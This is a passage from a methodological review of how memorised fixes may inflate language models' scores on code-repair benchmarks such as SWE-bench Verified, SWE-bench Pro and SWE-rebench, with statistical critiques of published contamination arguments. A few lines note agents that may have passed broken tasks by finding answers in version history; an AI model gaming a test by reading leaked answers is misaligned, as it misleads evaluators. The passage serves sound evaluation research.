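To find out whether rewriting itself makes tasks harder, the researchers applied all four levels to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model can't have memorised those fixes, so e is zero and any drop equals h. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of the tasks both before and after rewriting.

This comparison is called a difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in one group from the change in another, which removes whatever the two changes share.

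| GPT-5.4-mini | Original | Rewritten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Newer tasks | 17.27% | 17.27% | 0 points |
| Difference between the drops | | | 11.2 points |

In terms of the formula, the difference is

D_old − D_new = (h_old − h_new) + e·(u − u′)

If rewriting makes old and new tasks harder by the same amount, the first bracket is zero and the 11.2 points come from lost recall. The researchers conclude that the drop on Verified comes from losing familiar cues, not from harder tasks.

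The design is good, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. A score of 17.27% means 19 of the 110 newer tasks were solved. On Verified, the score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, a relative drop of 24%. The same relative drop would take the score on the newer tasks from 17.27% to about 13.1%, a loss of about 4 points, or four to five tasks. The standard error of the 17.27% is about 3.6 points, so chance could easily hide a drop of that size.

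Using the same tasks in both versions makes the comparison more precise, but not by enough. Suppose a single run of each version had shown the model losing five of its 19 tasks and gaining none. If the two versions were equally hard, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, which most researchers wouldn't count as significant.

The control is stronger evidence against an equal fall in points. A drop of 11.2 points would have meant losing 12 of the 19 tasks the model had solved, and it did not lose nearly that many. But it had few solved tasks to lose, and those 19 are probably among the easiest, so it might solve them whatever names are used.

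An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point fall would require roughly 1,200 newer tasks if the two scores varied independently, and fewer if both versions used the same tasks. The control would also be more sensitive with models that solve more of the newer tasks, but the researchers ran it only on GPT-5.4-mini.

Rewriting's effect on the agent's effort differs more clearly between the two groups. It increased the average number of actions by 8% on the newer tasks and by 76% on Verified. The amount of text the agent had to read grew by 22% and 255%, respectively. Something about the original form of the Verified tasks evidently saves the model a lot of work.

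### Familiarity with a project

A model that knows the projects could skip that work even if it remembers none of the fixes. Someone who knows Django well would also look under `django/db/models/` for a bug in a model field, and would be slower if somebody renamed every folder. This familiarity is part of g, so losing it adds to h. Rewriting then lowers performance more on Django than on a project the model hardly knows, and the first bracket in the formula is no longer zero.

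The newer tasks provide some evidence for this explanation. Among them, effort increased more in long-standing, widely used repositories. The model can't have memorised the fixes for those tasks, so knowledge of the repositories is a more likely reason.

The researchers also applied SchrodingerRepo to SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about how a codebase works. On 144 questions about three projects, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, and renaming alone lowered it to 66.4. These questions have no developer patch to remember, so names must also matter for some other reason. DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only about half a point, but it took 43% more actions.

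Newer issues from the same projects as Verified would make a better control, as in Liang and colleagues' recall tests. If scores dropped more on the old Django tasks than on the newer ones, that would suggest the model remembers the old fixes. Any extra drop on the newer Django tasks, compared with equally new tasks from obscure projects, would indicate how much familiarity with Django helps.

Whether to remove the benefit of familiarity depends on what the evaluation is for. The original names suit a test of how useful a model would be to Django's maintainers. The score under those names could overestimate the model's usefulness to a company with private code, but the score under names such as `LedgerSuite` could underestimate it, because the company's programmers presumably choose names that describe what their code does.

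### Names that mislead

`QuerySet` describes a set of results from a database query, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests bookkeeping. Replacing the first name with the second hides a cue that might trigger recall, but it also misleads the reader about what the code does.

Experiments with different kinds of names can separate the two effects. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) showed models a piece of code and two descriptions, and asked which was right. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and equally often with neutral placeholders such as `var0`, but only 76% of the time with names taken from the program that the wrong description belonged to. Placeholders hide the original names just as completely, so the drop must come from the misleading content of the borrowed names.

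Neutral names can also lower performance. Shen and colleagues found that placeholders lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate from 88% to 84% on a test of finishing partly written functions, while misleading names lowered it to 73%. In another test, the models had to infer a variable's type from code that determined it, and changing the variable's name had no consistent effect. Names seem to matter less when the answer is visible nearby, which is seldom true for an agent searching a large repository.

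Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) also found direct evidence that names can trigger recall. In *When Names Disappear*, they asked models to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. They then changed the inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. Llama 4 Maverick did so nine times with the original names, five times with names made of look-alike characters, and three times with names that suggested the wrong behaviour. Some of those old outputs were probably memorised, and the names helped the model retrieve them.

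However, a greater loss of recall didn't always bring a larger drop in accuracy. In the main experiment by Le and colleagues, look-alike names lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on the original inputs from 80% to 56%, while misleading names lowered it only to 76%, even though they removed more of the recalled outputs. Most of the larger drop probably occurred because strings of nearly identical characters are hard to tell apart.

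Similar results can therefore be interpreted in very different ways. *RepoMirage* (2026) also alters the repositories that agents work in and finds that frontier agents resolve far fewer issues, but it attributes the loss to weak reasoning about repository context, not to recall. Evaluators who want to measure recall should at least run a version with neutral names alongside the one with invented names, since a drop that appears only with invented names probably comes from difficulty reading the code.

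### More natural rewriting

In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the rewritten code natural. They replaced names with synonyms, such as `result` for `total`, and used only structural changes that people had rated as natural in an earlier study. They applied these changes to Defects4J and to GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023, and prompted each model ten times with each version of each bug. The table covers the three models they tested on both benchmarks. For each model, it includes only bugs the model had solved at least once in the original version.

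| Model | Defects4J: bugs | Change in success rate | GitBug-Java: bugs | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | −4.9 points | 37 | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 349 | −4.0 points | 17 | +1.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | −5.8 points | 15 | −8.7 points |

This is another difference-in-differences, with smaller effects. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scores fell by 5 to 6 points more on the older benchmark than on the newer one, GitBug-Java, as we would expect if the models had lost some help from recall. For GPT-4o-mini, scores fell more on GitBug-Java. None of the changes on GitBug-Java is statistically significant, and it has too few bugs to support firm conclusions. It also isn't a clean control, because the models' training cutoffs fall at about the end of the period it covers, so the models may have seen many of its fixes.

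De Koning and colleagues found that replacing names with synonyms rarely lowered success rates on its own. The change that most consistently harmed the stronger models' results was nesting an `else if` inside an `else` block. The invented names in SchrodingerRepo did lower success rates, but the two findings about names are compatible. De Koning and colleagues gave each model the faulty function and a failing test, so the models didn't need names to find the bug, and synonyms keep most of the meaning.

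For four open models, the researchers could also compare the drops with the loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The drops were largest for bugs in the files with the lowest loss, which is consistent with recall of familiar code. But for three of the models, the drops grew again in the files with the highest loss. The models had little familiarity with those files, so rewriting probably just made the code harder to process.

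The choice of bugs exaggerates the drops, especially for weak models. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of solving each bug per prompt. In ten prompts, it will solve only 46% of the bugs at least once, and its average success rate on those bugs will be 13%. In ten new prompts, its success rate on the same bugs will be 6%, even if nobody has rewritten the code. StarCoder2's result looks almost exactly like this, falling from 13.9% to 6.1%. The effect is much smaller for models that solve most of their bugs reliably. Selecting the bugs in one set of runs and measuring both versions of the code in fresh runs avoids it entirely.

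## Using tasks newer than the model, or never published

A model may still remember part of the old fix after a task is rewritten. Evaluators can avoid this by using post-cutoff tasks or private tasks, whose fixes nobody has published. The model can't have seen the fixes for either kind, so its resolve rate equals g, the rate without exposure.

### ConDefects, an early dated dataset

Wu and Zhang (2023), in *ConDefects*, collected bugs too new to be in ChatGPT's training data, which then ended in September 2021. They used programs submitted to the contest site AtCoder between October 2021 and September 2023. For each accepted program, they searched the same person's earlier attempts for a wrong answer with a single faulty statement, which gave them a bug and its fix. ConDefects has 1,254 faulty Java programs and 1,625 faulty Python programs, and users can select programs from any date range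 within the two years.

Every program in the collection is now older than the training cutoffs of current models. Any fixed set of new bugs ages this way, so later projects keep adding tasks.

### Collecting new issues automatically

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the slowest part of making a repair task, which is getting an old version of a project to install and run. It started with about 450,000 GitHub pull requests linked to issues and filtered them much as SWE-bench did. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. After the usual test runs, 21,336 tasks remained, and 294 of them formed the first benchmark.

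Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves, five times per task, in the same scaffold. They record when each issue and pull request was created, and mark a result as possibly contaminated if it includes issues older than the model's release.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. An agent installs each project, using only package versions that existed at the time of the bug. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and the researchers planned to add more every month.

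Those first tasks come from issues created between January 2024 and April 2025, regardless of which model is tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the best result, came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included many of the 2024 fixes. Its resolve rate was nevertheless fairly stable across the quarters in which the issues were created, with no clear drop on the newest ones. This is some evidence against a large boost from recalling recent fixes. It is weaker evidence about SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes have had years to spread through other repositories and discussions.

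### What a date can guarantee

When selecting tasks newer than the model, the model's release date is a safer limit than its training cutoff, which may be unpublished or inexact. The release date only works for a fixed snapshot of the model.

Both the issue and the fix have to be new. A pull request from last month may resolve an issue from 2023 in which somebody had already suggested the solution, and the model may have been trained on that discussion.

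The fix can also be older than either date. Programmers sometimes repair a bug by restoring lines from an earlier version or copying a correction from another branch. An evaluator can catch some of these cases by searching the project's earlier history for the lines the patch adds. Even when the fix is new, the code around it may have been public for ten years, and training on that code can still raise the model's score.

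Fixes written after the model's training cutoff are already public by the time anyone runs the test, so the evaluator still has to block network access and hide the later version history.

### Small monthly samples

Requiring tasks to be newer than the model leaves few to test on. According to the news site AI-Radar, the SWE-rebench round for January 2026 had 48 new tasks and the February round had 57. Five models appear in both of AI-Radar's reports.

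| Model | January | February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 points |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 points |

Five models from five companies are very unlikely to have all improved this much in a month under the same names, so the February tasks were probably easier. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same round.

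Even within a round, small differences mean little. With 48 tasks and a resolve rate near 50%, the standard error from the choice of tasks is up to 7 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 625 tasks, or roughly a year of rounds at this pace. By then, many of the tasks would be older than the models people wanted to compare. Harbor, a platform for running benchmarks, lists 860 tasks in the SWE-rebench leaderboard set, but only the latest monthly groups are new to a recent model.

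### Why a lower score doesn't measure inflation

Badertdinov and colleagues compared models' scores on Verified with their scores on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | Verified | SWE-rebench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 points |
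| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 points |

They concluded that contamination might have inflated some models' scores on Verified. The difference between an old benchmark and a new one is

S_old − S_new = (g_old − g_new) + e·u

Only e·u is inflation. If the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, recall accounts for 18.4 of the March model's 39.7 points on Verified. If the new tasks are hard enough to lower g by 15 points, recall accounts for 3.4. If they are easier than the old ones, recall accounts for more than 18.4.

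SWE-rebench is probably harder than Verified. OpenAI's reviewers removed unclear and unfair tasks from Verified by hand, whereas Badertdinov and colleagues had to rely on a language model trained on those reviewers' labels. The model correctly judged whether an issue was clear in 79% of test cases, but always giving the more common answer would have been right in 80%. It correctly judged whether the tests were fair in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower scores.

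A result from *ConDefects* shows how much benchmarks can differ in difficulty, even for a method that can't memorise them. Wu and Zhang tested Ochiai, a formula with no training data that ranks a program's statements by how closely their execution is associated with failing tests. It ranked the faulty statement first in 14.71% of the Java programs from the older Defects4J, but in only 5.72% of those from ConDefects. Many readers would attribute a similar drop in a language model's accuracy to contamination.

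The test set-ups also differed. The best systems on the Verified leaderboard resolved more than 60% of the tasks, while the best result on SWE-bench-Live was 19.25%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues ran this combination on Verified with the same settings, it scored 43.20%. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from the greater effort put into the leaderboard results.

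That still leaves a gap of 24 points. Familiarity with the projects explains little of it, since the system resolved 22.96% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the others. Patch size could explain more. The system resolved 48% of tasks whose developer patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose patch touched three or more files. The fix is one or two lines long in almost a third of Verified tasks, while the median patch in SWE-bench-Live is 24 lines. Nobody has recalculated the Verified score for SWE-bench-Live's mix of patch sizes, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to recall.

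Running models with different release dates on the same tasks would give a better estimate of recall, and SWE-rebench allows a rough version of this. Models released before March 2025 are unlikely to have seen the January 2025 tasks, but some later models may have. From the January tasks to the March–April ones, the four older models' scores rose by 1.9 points on average, while the nine results from newer models stayed level. Recall would give the newer models this kind of relative advantage on the January tasks. But the difference is under 2 points and could easily be chance, since the percentages imply only 117 January tasks and 105 March–April tasks. The newer models also may not have trained on any data from January.

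### A secret list of public fixes

Keeping tasks private avoids the need to find new ones as newer models are released, but benchmarks differ in what they keep private. For *SWE-bench-secret*, Kio (2024) assembled 457 tasks from three popular GitHub projects without naming the projects. Researchers submit an agent, Kio's system runs it, and the researchers receive results and logs with the projects' names removed.

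Keeping these tasks secret prevents anyone from tuning an agent on them, but a model may still have trained on the fixes, which are in public repositories.

Kio tested only 58 of the tasks because of time and cost limits. Using GPT-4o, the agent SWE-agent resolved one (1.72%) and AutoCodeRover resolved two (3.45%), compared with 18.33% and 19.00% on public tasks. Chance alone can't plausibly explain drops this large. Recall doesn't explain them well either, because the agents resolved only tasks from 2024, which Kio puts after the model's training data, and none from 2022 or 2023. However, 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 came from one project, which Kio excluded from the earlier years, so either the year or the project could be responsible for this pattern.

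### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 tasks into three sets with different kinds of protection.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Is the code public? | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | No | No |

The public and held-out sets use only projects with copyleft licences, because Deng and colleagues expect developers of commercial models to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. This is a guess that outsiders can't check. The fixes in the held-out set are public, but the list of them is kept secret so that the set can be used to detect models tuned to the public set. Only the commercial set, which Scale AI bought from start-ups, has fixes that were never public.

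The tasks are larger than those in Verified, with developer patches averaging 107 lines across four files. People rewrote each description, adding requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. One task asks for Google Books to be added as a data source in Open Library, a book catalogue. Its requirements give the name of the new function, `stage_from_google_books`, so a model doesn't need to have memorised it. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. The model's exposure to the tasks in training was the same in both runs, so a change in the description alone can triple a score.

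The commercial scores are lower than the public ones.

| Model | Public | Public, with a $2 limit per task | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | — | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | — | 13.5% | 10.1% |

Deng and colleagues don't make clear whether the $2 limit applied to the commercial runs. GPT-5's gap is 10 points if it did and 26 if it didn't. They attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of company code. Recall of the public fixes and familiarity with the public projects could also contribute, and these results can't show how much each of the three contributed.

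### What an API run reveals

Running a private task on an API-only model reveals it to the provider, because the agent sends the issue, every file it opens and every patch it tries. Kio requires agents to read the tasks from local files to keep the data secure, but the agents reached GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure API. Deng and colleagues restricted their detailed analysis to the public set to avoid leaking the commercial one, but they had already run commercial tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

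If the evaluator keeps the developer patch and the hidden tests on a separate machine for grading, the provider doesn't receive them. It still receives any correct patch the model writes. A contract can forbid the provider from training on this traffic, but the evaluator can't confirm that the provider complies.

The first run of a private task on any provider's models is therefore the most trustworthy. Evaluators can record which companies have received each task, keep some tasks in reserve, and compare later models' scores on used and unused tasks. If they choose the reserved tasks at random, the two groups should be about equally difficult, and consistently higher scores on the used tasks would suggest that the provider had trained on them.

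### SWE-bench Pro as a replacement

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had probed models for recall and found it less frequent and less severe than on Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July.

The reason was faulty tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI had those reviewed twice. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, software engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests required details that the description didn't mention, some descriptions left out requirements or were misleading, and some tests were so weak that incomplete fixes passed.

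The July post reports no new test for contamination, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that models had memorised more of Pro. But a model gains more from having memorised a task when the task is broken, as happened on Verified.

Models pass some of these tasks, according to OpenAI's figures. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers counted 482 tasks with no serious fault and about 69 that were broken mainly because their tests were too weak, for a total of 551. The best model must therefore have passed at least 36 others, whose faults should have made them hard to pass. Using the agents' count, the minimum is 26. The model may have remembered the fixes, found them in the version history or guessed well, or the faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought.

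OpenAI also notes that scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower figure matches Deng and colleagues' score for GPT-5 at medium effort with the $2 limit. GPT-5 at high effort reached 41.8% in their main results, so part of the rise probably comes from more generous settings rather than better models or more recall.

The audit covers only the public set. Deng and colleagues built the held-out and commercial tasks in much the same way, so those may have similar faults. Keeping those tasks private protects their fixes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for flawed tests.

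### Copies of the public patches

Even if a copyleft licence keeps a project out of a training corpus, copies of its code may still get in. The audit *AgentSeal* searched for such copies for the 731 public tasks and found text from the developer patch in other repositories for 234 of them (32%). A filter that checks licences by repository would let a copy through if the repository holding it had a more permissive licence.

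The audit stresses that a task being available does not mean a model has memorised it. It has no dates for the 234 matches, so some copies may have appeared after a given model's cutoff. Some may be forks of the original project, which would usually carry the same licence, and others may come from people running the benchmark. A stricter comparison with an index of code found overlapping content for only 12 tasks.

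The audit found the hidden test code in the original pull request for 148 tasks. The true number is probably much higher, because Deng and colleagues took the tests from the projects' own commits. The audit also lists 76 source repositories as probably included in The Stack v2, but that figure is hard to accept as it stands because the public set comes from only 11 repositories.

The audit shows that the licence is a weaker barrier than it looks, and it identifies tasks that an evaluator might examine first with a recall probe. None of this gives a value for e.

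### Where these benchmarks stand in late 2026

Developers still report scores on SWE-bench Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a model for scientific work, includes one. The model's developers changed the official test environment so that agents couldn't read the answers in the version history.

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, it advised having experienced programmers write tasks specifically for testing, and newer projects do this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 such tasks in 87 open-source projects. For each task, an engineer writes a request for a change to a fixed version of the code, along with a reference solution. The code is public, but the solution stays sealed and was never merged anywhere. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Comparing these scores with those on Verified wouldn't measure inflation, because the graders give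 partial credit rather than computing resolve rates, and Pigott chose tasks that are difficult for current models.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, resolving the task in 38.8% of its runs, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Fable 5.1 was 17 points behind Astra. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so the standard error can be as high as 15 points, which could account for the reversal. Specific Labs scored 640 runs, but repeated runs of a task don't show how a model would do on others.

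Readers also have to trust the makers of small private benchmarks. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, with the results of quality audits, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. That is difficult when the tasks have to stay secret. As a compromise, Pigott releases 24 of the 100 tasks, with their graders and results, and withholds the other 76. Outsiders can look for faults in the released tasks and, if those tasks are typical of the whole set, estimate how common such faults are in the rest.

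## Judging a paper's claim that memorisation did not matter

Many repair papers still report results on old public benchmarks and argue that memorisation doesn't explain them. The argument usually comes under "threats to validity", where researchers list what could make their conclusions wrong. *ASAD* (Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati, 2026) makes three common arguments in a single paragraph. Its system estimates how complex a bug is, then either asks a model for a direct fix or assembles a team of agents by prompting one model to play several roles.

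### "The score is far from perfect"

ASAD's highest fix rate on Defects4J was 32.5%, with DeepSeek-V3. Majdoub and colleagues write that if the models had simply retrieved memorised solutions, "we would expect near-perfect repair rates". They conclude that the models must have found the fixes by reasoning.

A score of 32.5% would show that memorisation did not matter only if a model remembered either every fix or none. Models usually remember part of their training data. In Cuadron and Gupta's recall test, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced about 14% of old public code that was probably in its training data. A model that recalled the fixes for 32.5% of the bugs and couldn't repair any others would also score 32.5%.

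A low score limits how much recall can have contributed, because recall can't account for more than the whole score. That limit is useful when the score is 2%, but for ASAD, recall could still account for anything from none of the fixes to all of them.

The argument works only if researchers know how often a model solves a task when it has memorised the fix. If that rate were 95%, a score of 32.5% would mean that the model had memorised at most about 34% of the fixes, but recall could still account for every success.

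The 32.5% also seems to count plausible patches rather than correct ones. ASAD produced plausible patches for 277 of the 854 bugs, or 32.4%, and correct patches for 223, or 26.1%.

### "Our method beats the baseline"

Majdoub and colleagues also argue that if contamination drove the results, ASAD "would not yield such structured and consistent improvements" over systems with fixed teams. This argument holds only if both methods use the same model and gain equally from recall, as the formula for the difference between two methods showed.

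Some of ASAD's comparisons probably fail the first condition. The paper lists 162 correct fixes for ChatRepair, the same number as in the title of ChatRepair's own paper, which used ChatGPT on 337 bugs. It lists 140 for another tool, AdverIntent-Agent, 83 fewer than ASAD. When Wu, Chen and colleagues reran AdverIntent-Agent on DeepSeek-V3 for *CausalRepair*, it fixed 171, which would reduce ASAD's lead to 52, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

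ASAD fixed far more Defects4J bugs than a plain request to the same model, DeepSeek-V3, which fixed only 10.7%. But ASAD can use up to five rounds of analysis and repair, with up to three tries per agent in each round. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to recall a fix. If it had a 10% chance of recalling one on each attempt, four attempts would raise that to 34%, which could more than triple the score without any repair ability.

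The fairest comparison in the paper is with ASAD-Fixed, which uses the same model but always creates three agents.

| Defects4J bugs | Number | ASAD | ASAD-Fixed | Difference in bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 165 | 38.1% | 37.4% | about +1 |
| Medium complexity | 277 | 31.3% | 32.6% | about −4 |
| High complexity | 412 | 29.1% | 26.4% | about +11 |

ASAD's lead is only about nine bugs out of 854, and it does worse than the fixed team on medium-complexity bugs. The improvement is therefore not consistent across complexity levels, although the argument requires it to be. Even a consistent lead could come from recall, because a method that prompts the model's memory more effectively could do so at every level.

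*Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair via Code Property Graphs and Temporal Execution Graphs* (2026) uses this argument more carefully. Its researchers reran two baselines, ReinFix and RepairAgent, on the same base model as their own tool, CT-Repair, and CT-Repair still did better. They acknowledge that they can't completely rule out leakage, and plan to test bugs from after the models' training cutoffs. However, CT-Repair uses a mixture of models, and whether the baselines used the same mixture needs checking. If they ran on only one of the models, their exposure wasn't fully matched to CT-Repair's.

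A method's lead is good evidence that it repairs code better if the methods use the same model snapshot, get the same number of attempts, and rank in the same order on tasks the model can't have memorised. Without that last condition, the lead is evidence only that the method scores higher on this benchmark with this model.

### "Earlier work found low leakage in these models"

To support this argument, Majdoub and colleagues cite Ramos and colleagues, who compared how well models predict code from old benchmarks and from newer projects. Majdoub and colleagues write that the Llama 3 and Mistral families "exhibit significantly lower leakage risks" than older models.

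The citation doesn't cover ASAD's best results, which came from DeepSeek-V3 (32.5%) and Qwen-3 (29.8%). Results for one model don't carry over to others.

Even for Llama, the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Llama 3.1 70B predicted code from Defects4J much better than code from new repositories, although Majdoub and colleagues write that the newer models treat old benchmarks much like unseen code. As discussed earlier, the test also can't distinguish memory of a fix from memory of the rest of the file.

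When a paper cites an earlier study as evidence that memorisation did not matter, a reader should check that the study covered the same model snapshot and benchmark, and that its test could detect memorised fixes. A finding of "no sign of memorisation" is weak evidence if the test would also miss most fixes known to be in the training data.

### "The patches do not resemble the developer patch"

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its 284 tasks fall into three categories: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The refactoring tasks come from real merged pull requests, so their solutions are public. The researchers measured in two ways how similar each passing refactoring or test-writing solution was to the reference solution.

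One measure is Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of lines that the two patches add, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

One measure of similarity between two patches is the number of lines they share divided by the number of distinct lines in the two together. The other compares the raw text of the patches as sequences of characters, and runs from 0 for no match to 1 for identical text.

| Task and model | Jaccard similarity | Sequence similarity | Shared lines, if patches are equally long |
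|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 68% |
| Refactoring, GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 52% |
| Test writing, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Test writing, GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 15% |

(The last column is 2J/(1 + J), calculated from the averages. The table shows each model in its own company's scaffold. Results in a minimal scaffold were nearly the same for test writing.)

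Raghavendra and colleagues take the refactoring figures to mean that solutions share a third to half of their added lines with the reference. That understates the overlap, because Jaccard similarity counts unmatched lines from both patches. If the patches are equally long, a value of 0.51 means that about two thirds of each patch's lines also appear in the other.

High overlap doesn't prove recall here either. Refactoring often involves moving existing code, and 64% of these tasks specify the new code's interface, so two programmers who had never seen each other's work could produce many of the same lines.

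The researchers expected memorisation to produce a cluster of patches with similarities near 1, but they published only averages. An average of 0.51 could come from patches that are all moderately similar, or from a set in which 20% are exact copies and the rest average 0.39. They also didn't publish figures for Opus 4.7 on the refactoring tasks, where it had the highest score. They acknowledge that their test "doesn't prove the absence of contamination", which is more accurate than their other conclusion, that the agents wrote their solutions independently.

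A model may remember how a fix works without copying its text, so a patch that looks little like the developers' patch can still come from recall. Wu, He and colleagues give this as a reason not to use patch similarity to detect contamination, and add that an agent's long series of edits can reshape the final patch. A model can also produce a patch similar to the developers' without recalling it, by inferring the fix from the issue.

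Both problems can arise with one short fix. In the Defects4J bug Lang-61, a text search continues into deleted characters because it uses the buffer's capacity instead of the text's length. The developers fixed it by changing one line to `int len = size - strLen + 1;`. Wu, Chen and colleagues note that `size - strLen` would be equally correct if the loop used `<=` instead of `<`. A model that remembered the developers' fix could write this second version and have a Jaccard similarity of 0, while a model that had never seen the fix could write the first version and have a similarity of 1.

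A patch that differs from the developers' is weak evidence that the model had memorised nothing, because a model's successful patches often differ from each other even when what it has memorised stays the same. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) found that when the same model fixed a bug in at least two set-ups, its patches changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J.

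*AgenticRepair* (2026) relies more heavily on similarity. None of its system's 298 patches for SEC-bench, the security benchmark discussed earlier, exactly matched the developers' patch, and the average Jaccard similarity was about 0.12. The researchers conclude that the system "synthesizes novel repairs rather than reproducing memorized patches". These figures are evidence against widespread copying, but they don't rule out remembered logic or locations. The average overlap in which files the patches changed was much higher, at 0.58, which could come from memory or from good diagnosis. If the 298 patches include failed ones, those would also lower the average similarity, which would then not show how similar the successful patches were.

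Researchers could make this argument much stronger by also measuring similarity on tasks newer than the model, with fixes of about the same size. If the model's patches for old tasks were no closer to the developers' patches than its patches for new ones, word-for-word recall would be an unlikely explanation for the score. Researchers should publish the full distribution of similarity scores for the successful patches, or at least the share above several thresholds. The result would apply only to recall that makes the text of the model's patch resemble the developers' patch.

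### "The benchmark came out after the cutoff"

A model may have memorised a benchmark's answers even if the benchmark was released after the model's training cutoff, because the answers may be older than the benchmark. *DebugRepair* (2026) overlooks this with HumanEval-Java, which was released after GPT-3.5's cutoff. It calls the benchmark "temporally isolated" and treats its tool's gains there as evidence that memorisation isn't responsible. HumanEval-Java consists of the HumanEval programming exercises translated into Java, with bugs added. The original exercises and their Python solutions were public by July 2021, before GPT-3.5's cutoff that September. A model could remember how to solve an exercise in Python and use that knowledge to repair the Java version.

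DebugBench, another of ASAD's benchmarks, has a similar problem. It takes correct solutions from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and adds bugs generated by GPT-4. The bugs are new, but the correct solutions were public before the bugs were added. GPT-5's fix rate of 82.2% in the ASAD experiments was measured on 500 of these tasks.

Any protection Defects4J-Trans offers against memorisation also comes from the rewriting, not the release date. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that it was released after DeepSeek-V3's cutoff, but the underlying bugs are old. They conclude from CausalRepair's 289 fixes on the benchmark that memorisation is unlikely to be the only reason for the tool's success, which is reasonable. They also conclude that contamination is unlikely to have affected its effectiveness significantly. This is a much stronger claim and would need an estimate of how much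 recalling training data improved the tool's results.

New bugs also stop being a post-cutoff test once models with later cutoffs come out, as happened with ConDefects. CausalRepair fixed 21 of 29 bugs in a collection whose fixes date from after March 2023. This would be a post-cutoff test for an early version of ChatGPT, but DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. Wu, Chen and colleagues present the result as a test on recent real-world code, not as a control for contamination, and readers shouldn't treat it as one.

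The argument works only for post-cutoff tasks with no older solution to the same problem.

### Claims that stay within the evidence

Some papers only acknowledge the problem. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of security fixes, acknowledges that models' training data may include its vulnerabilities or patches, which could inflate performance, but it doesn't tell readers which conclusions might be wrong.

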